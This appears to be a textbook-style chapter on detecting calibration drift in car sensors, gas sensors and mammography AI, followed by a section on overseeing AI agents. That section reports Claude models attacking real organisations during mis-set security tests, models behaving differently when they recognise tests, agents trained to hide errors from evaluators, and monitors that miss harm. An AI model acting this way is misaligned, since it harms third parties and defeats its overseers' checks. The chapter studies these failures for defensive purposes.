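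An internal world model that nobody can check is of little use in an assurance case, so the advice to check a language model's output with external tools still holds. A verifier can prove that a program written by the model meets its specification, whatever the model's internal state, but if the model sends an e-mail on someone's behalf, no verifier can establish that it has understood the recipient's situation.

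## Detecting calibration drift after deployment

The stopping-distance argument for the car holds only while its two cameras stay aligned as they were when engineers measured them. The argument allows the software to underestimate the disparity by at most 1.95 pixels. A jolt that turns one camera by 0.11° in the direction that makes objects seem farther away uses up that allowance. A turn of 0.5° in the same direction reduces the disparity by 8.7 pixels, and the software then estimates that an obstacle 26 m away is about 48 m away, although both images still look normal.

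Calibration drift is a change over time in how an instrument or pipeline turns the same world state into data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists causes of drift in cars, including heat, vibration that shifts sensors relative to each other, and faults in a camera's built-in software.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

An instrument is calibrated if its readings match the quantity it measures to within a stated tolerance. A system's probabilities are calibrated if events to which it assigns a 90% probability happen 90% of the time. When the instrument drifts, the probabilities usually become wrong too.

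In the fog example, the detector had a false-alarm rate of 10%, and an alarm raised the probability of a pedestrian from 0.5 to 0.89. Suppose moisture behind the lens cover raises the false-alarm rate to 30%. The correct probability is now

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.73

The software still reports 0.89, because it calculates with the old rate.

### A changed channel or a changed world

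The moisture also raises the share of frames with an alarm from 45 to 55%. A busier road could cause the same rise if the detector worked as before but pedestrians appeared in 64% of frames instead of 50%. An alarm would then be right 93% of the time, so the stated probability should go up, whereas with the faulty detector it should go down. Because the alarm rate is the same in both cases, it can't show which correction to make. An operator can find out by testing the detector on a road known to be empty, where it will sound in 30% of frames if the detector has changed and in 10% if only the traffic has.

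The same ambiguity affects electronic noses, which are arrays of gas sensors with software that recognizes patterns in their signals. *Miniaturized Electronic Noses for Food Quality and Safety* warns that when one monitors an oil for weeks, a change in its sensors can look like a change in the oil. *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays* distinguishes ageing and poisoning of the sensor material from the effects of uncontrolled temperature and humidity. An engineer can measure humidity and correct for it, but an aged sensor must be recalibrated against a known gas.

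### A camera turned by half a degree

If a camera turns by 0.5° relative to a lidar, the two disagree about where an object 50 m away is by

50 × tan(0.5°) = 0.44 m

The error grows with distance, from 0.09 m at 10 m to 0.87 m at 100 m. When software overlays the lidar points on the camera image, the points from a pedestrian half a metre wide and 50 m away land almost entirely on the background beside her. A sideways shift of the camera instead moves nearby objects more in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 5 cm shift moves an object 50 m away by one pixel and an object 5 m away by ten. Du, He and Lu (2026), in *RECO*, make the same distinction for roadside cameras. They also separate lasting drift from brief jitter, for example when a heavy lorry shakes the pole and the camera returns to its old position.

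*MambaFusion* (2026) simulated calibration errors in a system that detects objects with cameras and lidar. Camera errors of 0.5° and 5 cm lowered its nuScenes detection score from 73.2 to 70.8 out of 100, and errors of 1° and 10 cm lowered it to 67.9. With the larger errors, adding a component that learns to align the two sensors' data reduced the loss from 5.3 to 3.2 points.

It also matters which sensor has moved. In *FlowCalib*, Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp (2026) turned the lidar by 3° in one test and the camera by 3° the other way in another, which produced the same misalignment between the two. Four object detectors became much less accurate when the lidar was turned, but their accuracy hardly changed when the camera was, because they locate objects mainly by lidar. Comparing the two sensors therefore shows that they disagree, but not which one moved. If the camera has turned and software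 shifts the lidar data to match it, the software makes correct positions wrong.

*FlowCalib* instead checks the lidar against the car's own motion. When the car drives straight, a signpost in front should come directly towards it. If the lidar has turned by 0.5°, the signpost appears to move 9 cm sideways for every 10 m driven. The method detected 80% of errors between 0.5 and 1°, and 90% of those between 2 and 5°. It found 23 of the 93 errors in which the lidar had only tilted up or down, and it raised a false alarm for 187 of 714 samples with errors of at most 0.4°. If 100 cars in a fleet of 10,000 had a misaligned lidar, one check of each car would find about 80 of them and wrongly flag about 2,600 others. The test also used human labels to remove moving objects, and a car in service would not have those labels.

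A detector that compares camera images with lidar points did much better in *Cal or No Cal?* (Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues, 2025). It caught 98% of rotations between 0.5 and 1° with no false alarms. But the aligned test frames had errors of at most 0.1°, and the training and test frames came from the same car, so the false-alarm rate could be higher across a fleet.

### A software upgrade in breast screening

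In breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Researchers ran a commercial AI called Mia on mammograms taken from 55,916 women in the Grampian region of Scotland between 2016 and 2019. At the developer's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%.

A threshold chosen for the site lowered Mia's recall rate, but the rate then jumped on particular dates. The image files showed that the jumps came from software upgrades, which four of the five X-ray machines had received at different times. Mia itself had not changed, yet its monthly recall rate was 8.3 to 13.2% on images made with the old software and 23.8 to 38.6% on images made with the new software.

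The staggered dates are strong evidence that the channel had changed, because a change in the women's health would not have followed each machine's upgrade. The first human reader's recall rate also stayed similar, at 3.8 to 6.9% before the upgrade and 2.5 to 7.9% after it. Setting a separate threshold for each software version reduced Mia's recall rate to 13.0%. Among the women whose images were not used to set these thresholds, Mia flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found by screening, compared with 298 at the preset threshold and 261 for the first human reader.

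In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography AI at 12 London sites without letting it influence any decisions. They had set its thresholds using images from about 2016. In late 2023, it recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUC for cancers found at screening was still 0.98, the same as on the older images. The AI ranked the women as well as before, but its thresholds no longer suited its scores.

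After about two weeks, the team raised the thresholds, and the AI's recall rate fell to 6.7% in the first service and 10% in the second. The human readers' rate was 4.7% in both, so only the first service met the goal of keeping the AI within two percentage points of the human reader. Kelly and colleagues attribute the drift to newer X-ray machines, human readers who had become more selective and a different mix of patients, so both the channel and the world had probably changed. In their larger study of past images, the recall rate was 10.9% on a newer model of machine and 6.3% on an older one from the same manufacturer.

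### Gas sensors that age

Chemical sensors can drift even when nobody has upgraded or knocked them. *Temperature‐Modulated MEMS Gas Sensor Array Enabled by Physics‐Informed Deep Learning* tested an array designed to give early warning of battery fires. After 60 days of continuous operation, the sensors' resistance had risen and they responded more weakly to gas. The system's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections into one number, was still 94.8% for detecting a target gas, but only 53.6% for identifying which of four gases it was and 30.7% for estimating its concentration. A developer who monitored only whether the system detected gas would have missed the drift.

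Yun, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring*, ran pairs of sensors, one cheap and one more expensive, at five places in a university laboratory from January to July 2026. To test for drift, they calibrated the cheap sensors with data from an initial period and measured their errors later. Any growth in those errors may partly reflect the change from winter to summer rather than ageing. The reference in each pair was just the more expensive sensor, which may also have drifted.

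Drift can also give a classifier a shortcut, as differences between scanners can. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) describes a 16-month experiment in which the sensors' readings in clean air jumped between recording sessions. Because the experimenters had presented the gases in batches, the jumps often coincided with a change of gas. A classifier could therefore identify some gases from the clean-air readings taken before the gas arrived. Presenting the gases in random order prevents this.

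### Five checks and what they miss

No single check covers every kind of drift, so a monitoring plan needs several.

| Check | Drift it misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Measure a fixed reference target | Faults that appear only in other conditions, such as heat | About 1 in 370 checks, with limits at three standard deviations |
| Compare overlapping sensors | Drift that all the sensors share | None in the *Cal or No Cal?* test, probably more across a fleet |
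| Track statistics of inputs and representations | Changes that leave the statistics alone, such as a slightly turned camera | On about one day in four, with 100 independent statistics and the same limits, plus alarms from real changes in the world |
| Check a labelled sample | Drift since the labels became available, and errors that the labels share | 1 in 20 checks, with 95% limits |
| Log every hardware and software change | Ageing, knocks and changes nobody reported | One for every harmless change, if each entry triggers a review |

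With a reference target, the engineer can trade detection delay against false alarms. If the check is daily, limits at three standard deviations cause about one false alarm a year. After a drift of one standard deviation, the reading exceeds those limits on only 2.3% of days, so detection takes six weeks on average. Averaging nine readings at each check cuts the noise to a third, and with the limits tightened to match, the same drift shows up in about two days. This works only if the noise is independent across the nine readings.

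*RASC* (2026) compared neighbouring sensors in a grid of 256 thermometers. Each sensor's readings varied by only about 0.09 °C over time, but the steady readings across the grid differed by up to 0.57 °C, about five times the factory specification. Since temperature changes smoothly across space, the paper attributes the excess to drift. If all 256 sensors had drifted upwards by 0.5 °C, comparing them with each other would not have revealed the drift, so the paper's recalibration method also uses 12 of the sensors as references.

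An engineer can monitor representations by training a classifier to distinguish last month's activations from this month's. Networks can identify scanners almost perfectly, so such a classifier would probably detect a scanner upgrade quickly, but it would also respond to many harmless changes.

The recall rate is simpler and needs no labels. At a rate of 11%, the figure for 100 women varies by about 3 percentage points by chance, so the jump to around 30% in Grampian would have been obvious within the first 100 or so images from an upgraded machine. But the recall rate barely reflects missed cancers. With 8 cancers per 1,000 women, an AI that began missing all of them would lower its recall rate by at most 0.8 percentage points.

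Only labelled cases can reveal that failure, and they accumulate slowly. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group of women. Their deployment detected 73 in about two months, so even checking all women as a single group would take at least four months. Cancers that appear between screenings take up to three years longer to confirm.

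A log can explain a jump that another check has found, as the software versions in the image files did in Grampian, but it cannot detect drift by itself. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* points out that developers regularly update approved products, so the log should also include the AI's own version.

### Choosing a response

Recalibrating the instrument is usually the best response when the channel has changed and a trustworthy reference is available. It leaves the network unchanged and restores the kind of data that earlier tests relied on. *Online gas classification at the edge* (2026) presents a chip that can recalibrate in the field by updating its stored description of each gas after a few exposures to known samples.

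If nobody can adjust the instrument, software can correct its readings but cannot restore lost information. Suppose an ageing sensor responds half as strongly as before. Doubling its readings restores the correct average but also doubles the noise. The software must therefore report the greater uncertainty along with the corrected readings.

Changing a decision threshold takes even less work, and it is enough if the scores have shifted but still rank cases correctly. Kelly and colleagues expect this to handle moderate drift, but think larger changes in how machines acquire images may require retraining. Retraining also makes sense when the world itself has changed, but it needs new labels and invalidates some of the old test evidence. If the fault is a loose camera, retraining fits the network to images from a loose camera, and repairing the camera later will cause another failure.

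Restricting how a system is used gives its operators time to correct the drift. The operator of the aged gas array could keep the alarm on but turn off the display that identifies the gas. A car whose cameras may have drifted could drive slowly enough to stop in time despite larger errors in its distance estimates. Taking the system out of use is the right choice when the possible error exceeds what the safety argument allows and no independent protection covers the difference.

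### Systems that correct themselves

Automatic recalibration saves work, but a faulty correction can do more damage than the drift. Ma and Yan (2026), in *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, tested software that realigns a camera and a lidar by matching edges in the image to jumps in the lidar's distances. They added known errors to recordings from Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset. When the added errors were small, the correction increased the average rotation error from 1.25° to 6.24°. When the calibration was already perfect, the software made it worse in all 27 recordings. Leaves, shadows and road texture also produce edges, and a wrong alignment often matched them better than the right one.

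The team then used the corrected calibration to estimate the car's path in 15 other recordings.

| Calibration used | Average error in the car's path | Mismatch in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.5 m | 1.98 pixels |
| With the added errors, uncorrected | 7.5 m | 1.97 pixels |
| Corrected automatically every time | 20.5 m | 1.94 pixels |

The mismatch is the distance between the predicted and detected positions of points in the image. It was smallest for the worst path, so using it to judge calibration would have favored the harmful corrections. Ma and Yan also looked for a rule that would accept only good corrections. They found no safe threshold among 2,748 candidates, so their guard rejected every one. The added errors were artificial and the recordings short, but *When Do Learned Priors Help Visual Inertial Estimation?* (2026) likewise found that letting software adjust an accurate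 calibration introduced a strong bias.

Self-adjusting thresholds carry a similar risk. A program that always held the recall rate at 5% would compensate for a scanner upgrade, but it would also suppress the extra recalls needed if more women had cancer.

Developers can first run the correction on a system that is already aligned, where it should change almost nothing. After deployment, the software can keep the last verified calibration until a new one passes a check against a target or sensor not used in the correction. Averaging corrections over time, as *RLCNet* (2025) does, reduces jitter but not an error that recurs in every frame.

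### What regulators expect for medical AI

A new threshold or a retrained network can count as a change to a medical device. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan along with a device. According to the FDA's guidance, the plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime.

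Neither set of rules sets a limit on acceptable drift, so each AI developer has to choose and justify its own. A change control plan could include a separate threshold for each version of a scanner's software. But hospitals and scanner manufacturers install the upgrades, so the AI developer can respond in time only if somebody reports them.

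## Overseeing AI agents that see only part of their situation

The maker of a breast-screening AI can at least read the scanner's software version from the image file. A language-model agent, which carries out tasks on a computer by calling tools, has to infer its surroundings from less uniform material: instructions from its developer and user, tool outputs, and often screenshots. On a long task, software also replaces the oldest part of this record with a summary, so the agent works partly from its own notes.

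The information an AI agent receives can be false, partial or out of date, and resized images can carry hidden instructions. Suppose an office assistant has to pay an invoice. The user may have named the wrong supplier. A search may have returned only the first page of results, with a credit note on the second. A colleague may have paid the invoice a minute after the assistant last looked. In each case, the assistant can reason correctly and still send money that isn't owed.

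### Acting on an old screenshot

An agent that works from screenshots takes a picture, sends it to a model, waits for the answer and then clicks. It sees nothing in between, so if a pop-up covers the button during that time, the agent won't notice as a person would. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed the gap between screenshot and click on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23.

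If something relevant on the screen changes at random, once a minute on average, the chance of a change during a 6.5-second gap is about 10%. An agent that takes 50 actions will then base about five of them on an outdated screen.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed web pages and five real websites that changed while the agent was deciding what to do. On some pages the layout moved, on others a price or stock level changed, and on others a one-time code expired. Seven agents failed every case. The other three handled every layout change because they select a button by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen. They failed all the remaining cases, because the "Buy" button keeps the same identity when the price changes. In one such case, an agent with permission to spend up to $600 on a ticket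 saw a price of $500, which rose to $700 before it clicked.

The remedy is to check the page again just before acting. Jiang and colleagues added software that records every change to a page's structure, text and layout while the model is thinking, and cancels the action if it finds any. This cut the time between the last observation and the action from around 10 seconds to about 0.13 seconds. If the page changed once a minute, about one action in 460 would then be based on an outdated view. The team tested the check on a single agent, with ten runs of each case. The agent failed all 14 cases without the check and none with it. A prompt warning the model to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, as one would expect, because being careful doesn't let a model see what happened after its last observation.

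The check also stops the agent when an advertisement refreshes, and it covers only the browser, so it would miss a window that another program opens on top. Xu instead compares screenshots and lists of open windows, which works across the whole desktop. This method stopped all 180 staged attacks that visibly changed the screen. It raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, though by the rule of three that is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. In 45 attacks that changed what a button did without changing how the page looked, it intervened only once, because of unrelated flicker. Two pages that produce identical screenshots are in the same feasible set, so comparing screenshots cannot distinguish them.

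### Told it was a simulation, connected to the internet

A second look helps only if the agent correctly interprets what it sees. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes security tests whose instructions were false from the start. In each test, a Claude model had to find a piece of secret text in a fictional company's network. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests, the machines were connected to the internet.

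Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed.

| Model | What it saw | What it concluded | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A live website with the same name as the fictional target | The company was real; in two runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise | Continued |
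| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | A public software registry, genuine security certificates and dates in 2026 | The internet was simulated | Published a harmful package, which ran on 15 real systems |
| An internal research model (one run) | Working computers near its assigned target, which had become unreachable | They belonged to the exercise; much later, that one belonged to an unconnected company | Stopped |

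Early in its run, Mythos 5 came close to recognising that it was on the real internet. It noted that publishing the package there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then rejected that possibility, partly because it did not recognise the organisations that had issued the certificates, and partly because it took the date as proof that the environment was staged. A model's training data end months before anyone uses the model, so the current date can look wrong to it. When automated scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters.

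In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. In a longer assessment, last updated on 10 September, Anthropic withdrew that claim, saying it should not have inferred what the models believed from their own statements alone. By then a wider search had also found a fourth incident, from January, bringing the total to seven runs.

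### Whether the false instruction explains the attacks

A false instruction matters because a prior changes how an agent should read each clue. Suppose the instruction makes an agent 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each sign of the real internet is three times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After one sign, the agent should still be 97% sure that it is in a simulation. After five independent signs, it should be only 29% sure. But the signs may not be independent, since a very elaborate simulation would account for all of them. In that case, five signs are weaker evidence than this calculation assumes, and the agent should remain more than 29% sure.

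Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew that the company was real, but assumed that it had permission because it could reach the site. Anthropic replayed its run from chosen points with small edits to what the model saw. Without edits, the model acted against the company in about 69% of replays. Adding a record showing that the business was several years old made little difference (67%), but correct information about permission changed what the model did. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the figure to 23%, nearly all of it harmless reading, and a note from the operator forbidding access lowered it to zero.

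The case of Mythos 5 is harder to excuse. Anthropic showed each tool output from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, and they judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly judged only three outputs, about 1%, to come from real systems. This comparison is not decisive, because the copies had not read the instruction about a simulation and so started with different expectations.

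In a stronger test, the researchers edited the evidence just before the model settled on its plan, making the signs of a real connection plainer. The share of replays in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. If a false belief that the target was simulated had been driving this behaviour, the model should have done it less often as that belief weakened. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every replay, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of them.

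"Might be real" leaves open that the model still thought a simulation more likely. In that case, it would not have acted against its own belief, but it would still have accepted a substantial risk to strangers for the sake of an exercise.

The model's own past actions seem to have made it more likely to continue. It stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing it read, but in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

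The internal research model is an intermediate case. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was a replica. The model judged that 31% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, while a separate copy put the figure at 66% for the same evidence. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognized the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Its original decision to stop is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed in July that newer models respond better.

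These experiments are limited because the replays begin in the middle of runs that had already gone wrong, other language models graded most of the results, and the findings about Mythos 5 come from one transcript. The evaluation organisation METR has agreed to investigate independently. On the present evidence, the false instruction and the open connection explain how all the incidents began, and Opus 4.7's mistaken belief that it had permission explains much of what it did. These factors do not explain why Mythos 5 continued after saying that the systems might be real.

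### When the agent can tell that it is being tested

Mythos 5 mistook the real world for a test. An agent that correctly recognizes a test poses a different problem, because its behaviour in the test may not carry over to real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it considers real and never in those it considers tests. If it recognizes 99% of test conversations as tests, it will misbehave in 0.01% of them. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 0.95% of them, which is 95 times the rate in testing.

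Those recognition rates are realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the records from each type of traditional test as tests, and mislabelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. It seemed to recognize most of the tests from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

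The team instead takes real conversations with an older model, cuts them off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. On three measures of test awareness, the rates for these simulated conversations were within 2.6 times those for real ones. The method was also more reliable than a set of deliberately difficult prompts at predicting whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. Among types whose rate changed by at least half, it got the direction right in 92% of comparable cases, against 54% for the difficult prompts. Its worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, when the real figure was 35.2. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a simulation of one million.

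Making a test environment realistic does not disguise an unusual task. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated coding environment that the UK AI Security Institute built. When the task was ordinary, models could hardly distinguish the simulation from real use. The best model was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same models recognised the simulation much more often when the scenario offered a chance to sabotage safety research.

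A model that suspects it is being tested may act more safely or less safely. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard, such as a request to combine two bottles that turn out to hold bleach and acid. The models' visible reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 19% of episodes with a single answer and 6% of those in which the model controlled a robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not. This correlation may not be causal, since an obvious hazard could make a model both more careful and more suspicious. By contrast, when Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, two newer models took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after stating that the environment was fake. Because it was fake, the result does not show what the models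 would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulation.

The format of a test can produce misleading results even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. In Alt's study, the share of unsafe actions was 14% when the models answered questions about an imagined robot and 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. Three open-weight models accounted for the increase, and the three closed models showed no measurable increase.

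### How partial feedback can reward hidden failures

The people who judge an agent also have an input channel, often a narrower one than the agent's. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare records of an agent's work, and training makes the agent more likely to produce the kind of record they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when those records are incomplete.

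In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a program that needs the driver. The evaluator sees only a log, and the agent can keep error messages from the CUDA installation out of it. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the installation failed and the agent hid the error, or the agent never tried to install it. The table uses the paper's values with a penalty of 1 for hiding an error, and assumes the evaluator considers these two explanations equally likely.

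| Outcome | Real value | What the log shows | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both programs installed | 11 | Two successes | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error shown | −4 | One success and one error | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | −5 | One success | −2 |
| CUDA not attempted | 1 | One success | −2 |

The last two rows have the same log, so they get the same score, −2, which is the average of −5 and 1. If CUDA installs correctly half the time, an agent that shows its errors is worth (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 on average and also scores 3.5. An agent that hides them is worth (11 − 5)/2 = 3 but scores (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, so training on the scores produces the agent that hides its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the evaluator overrates the agent more than before and the agent's score rises.

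A sufficiently suspicious evaluator removes the incentive to hide failures. If p is the probability that the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure, the ambiguous log scores 1 − 6p. The agent no longer gains by hiding a failure when this score falls below −4, which happens when p exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. But suspicion can also discourage the best choice. Suppose the evaluator is 90% suspicious and CUDA installs correctly only 10% of the time. The best choice is to leave CUDA alone, which is worth 1 but produces the ambiguous log, which now scores −4.4. Trying openly scores 0.1 × 11 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.5 on average, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail, because the error message shows that the agent hid nothing.

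This is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value so that the evaluator underrates it less. The agent can also do this by proving its success in a way that reduces the real value. In a second example, an installation that succeeds quietly is worth 6, and making no attempt is worth 1, but both leave the same quiet log. A long report proves success, but reading it takes effort worth 1 point, which leaves a value of 5. If the evaluator gives a quiet log only a 10% chance of meaning success, the quiet log scores 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, while the long report scores 5, so the agent learns to write long reports. If the evaluator instead gives a quiet log a 90% chance of meaning success, the quiet log scores 5.5, and the agent can get that score without installing anything.

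Lang and colleagues prove that whenever training on such scores prefers an agent that is not really the best, and rejects the one that is, at least one of the two faults must appear. For any agent,

average score − real value = average overestimate − average underestimate

The preferred agent has a higher score and a lower real value than the best agent, so its score minus its real value is larger. Then either its overestimate is larger, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimate is smaller, which is overjustification. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

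One remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the evaluator could see and how the evaluator interprets it. In four simulated cases where ordinary training had gone wrong, this produced the best behaviour in three, though the paper attributes one of those to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden a failure, so the algorithm cannot learn from the evaluator's comparisons how these two kinds of behaviour differ in value. The evaluator was also simulated, and the algorithm knew its beliefs exactly, but nobody knows a real evaluator's beliefs in such detail. Where possible, it is simpler to let the evaluator see more. A complete record of the commands, kept by software that the agent cannot change, would let the evaluator distinguish the last two rows of the table.

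### When the AI knows that the camera is wrong

Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator's observations depend only on what has happened in the environment. Their analysis does not cover an AI that writes the observations itself, such as one that manages someone's savings and falsely reports that they are growing.

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described a pure form of this problem, called eliciting latent knowledge. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people judge its plans by what a camera shows. One plan lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI predicts the consequences of each plan in detail, so its internal state encodes that the diamond will be gone, but the people still see a diamond on camera.

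People can train the AI to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", but they can supply the right answers only for cases they understand, and two rules fit those answers equally well. The AI could report what it has worked out about the diamond, or it could predict what a person watching the camera would say. The rules give different answers only when the camera footage misleads people, and in those cases the training answers are wrong or missing. A network that sorts stars from moons by their position has the same ambiguity, but a tester can resolve it by moving the stars. To test the AI in the same way, the tester would have to recognize cases where the footage is misleading enough to fool them too.

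Researchers can partly address this problem by staging deceptions in which they know the truth, then testing whether a method detects them. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, and linear probes could usually still read the right answer from the activations. That year, Fabien Roger and colleagues built text datasets in which all the measurements of an outcome could be falsified together. Their detection methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but left much room for improvement. A method that detects staged deceptions may miss one that no researcher would have thought of, and in 2024 Lang and colleagues still described the general problem as unsolved.

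The same question arose outside the laboratory in the Mythos 5 incident, when the model's reasoning called the internet simulated. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into sentences to check whether the model's internal state encoded that the internet was real. Of 234 actions whose reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) showed a signal that it was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool sometimes produces fabricated claims and there is no independent record of the model's belief to check them against.

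Asking the model was no more reliable. It admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the researchers told it the answer was a private note that no operator would read. When it had admitted possible harm and they asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time.

### What an overseer should settle beforehand

Suppose a company wants an agent to buy supplies online for up to $600 an order. The overseer can begin by listing pairs of situations that call for different actions, as an engineer does for a sensor, such as a test shop and a live one, or an order still open and one that a colleague has already placed. If the agent's inputs would be the same in both situations, the overseer has to add an input or make that decision without the agent. The overseer also needs to check their own statements to the agent, because those are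 inputs too. Checking the connections before the tests would have shown that the instruction saying there was no internet access was wrong.

The agent also needs a rule for when it cannot tell whether its actions have real effects. When asked, Mythos 5 once gave a 5% probability that its target was real. If harming a stranger is 100 times as bad as finishing the exercise is good, the expected harm is 0.05 × 100 = 5 and the expected gain is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so the model should have stopped. When the researchers pointed this out, it lowered its estimate to between 1 and 2% and carried on. A rule that depends on the agent's own estimate is therefore weak. A safer rule is to treat every effect as real until the overseer has confirmed otherwise from outside the environment, and to act only on systems that the instructions name.

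An agent must also be able to stop. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run, allowing the model to end a broken task without penalty. The model ended the task within four turns every time when the replay began after its target had disappeared. It ended the task within ten turns 40% of the time when the replay began at the point where its reasoning was about whether the internet was real. In the fourth incident, the model had tried to stop eight times, but a faulty setup kept it running.

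For facts that matter, the overseer needs a source that the agent does not write. For the purchasing agent, that could be the bank's record of payments and the shop's confirmation. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, a language model that reviews records afterwards, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But the same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that model had not described the harm in its reasoning. An overseer can run the monitor both with and without the agent's reasoning and look into any disagreement.

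Designers must also decide which actions require a new observation. An agent can compare products using a page it read ten seconds ago, but it should reread the price, stock and recipient immediately before paying, because they may have changed and the money may be hard to recover. If any of them differs, the agent should start over. The page could still change in the fraction of a second between this check and the payment. To close that gap, Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers accept an action together with a condition, such as buying "only if the price is at most $600", and carry it out only if the condition still holds.
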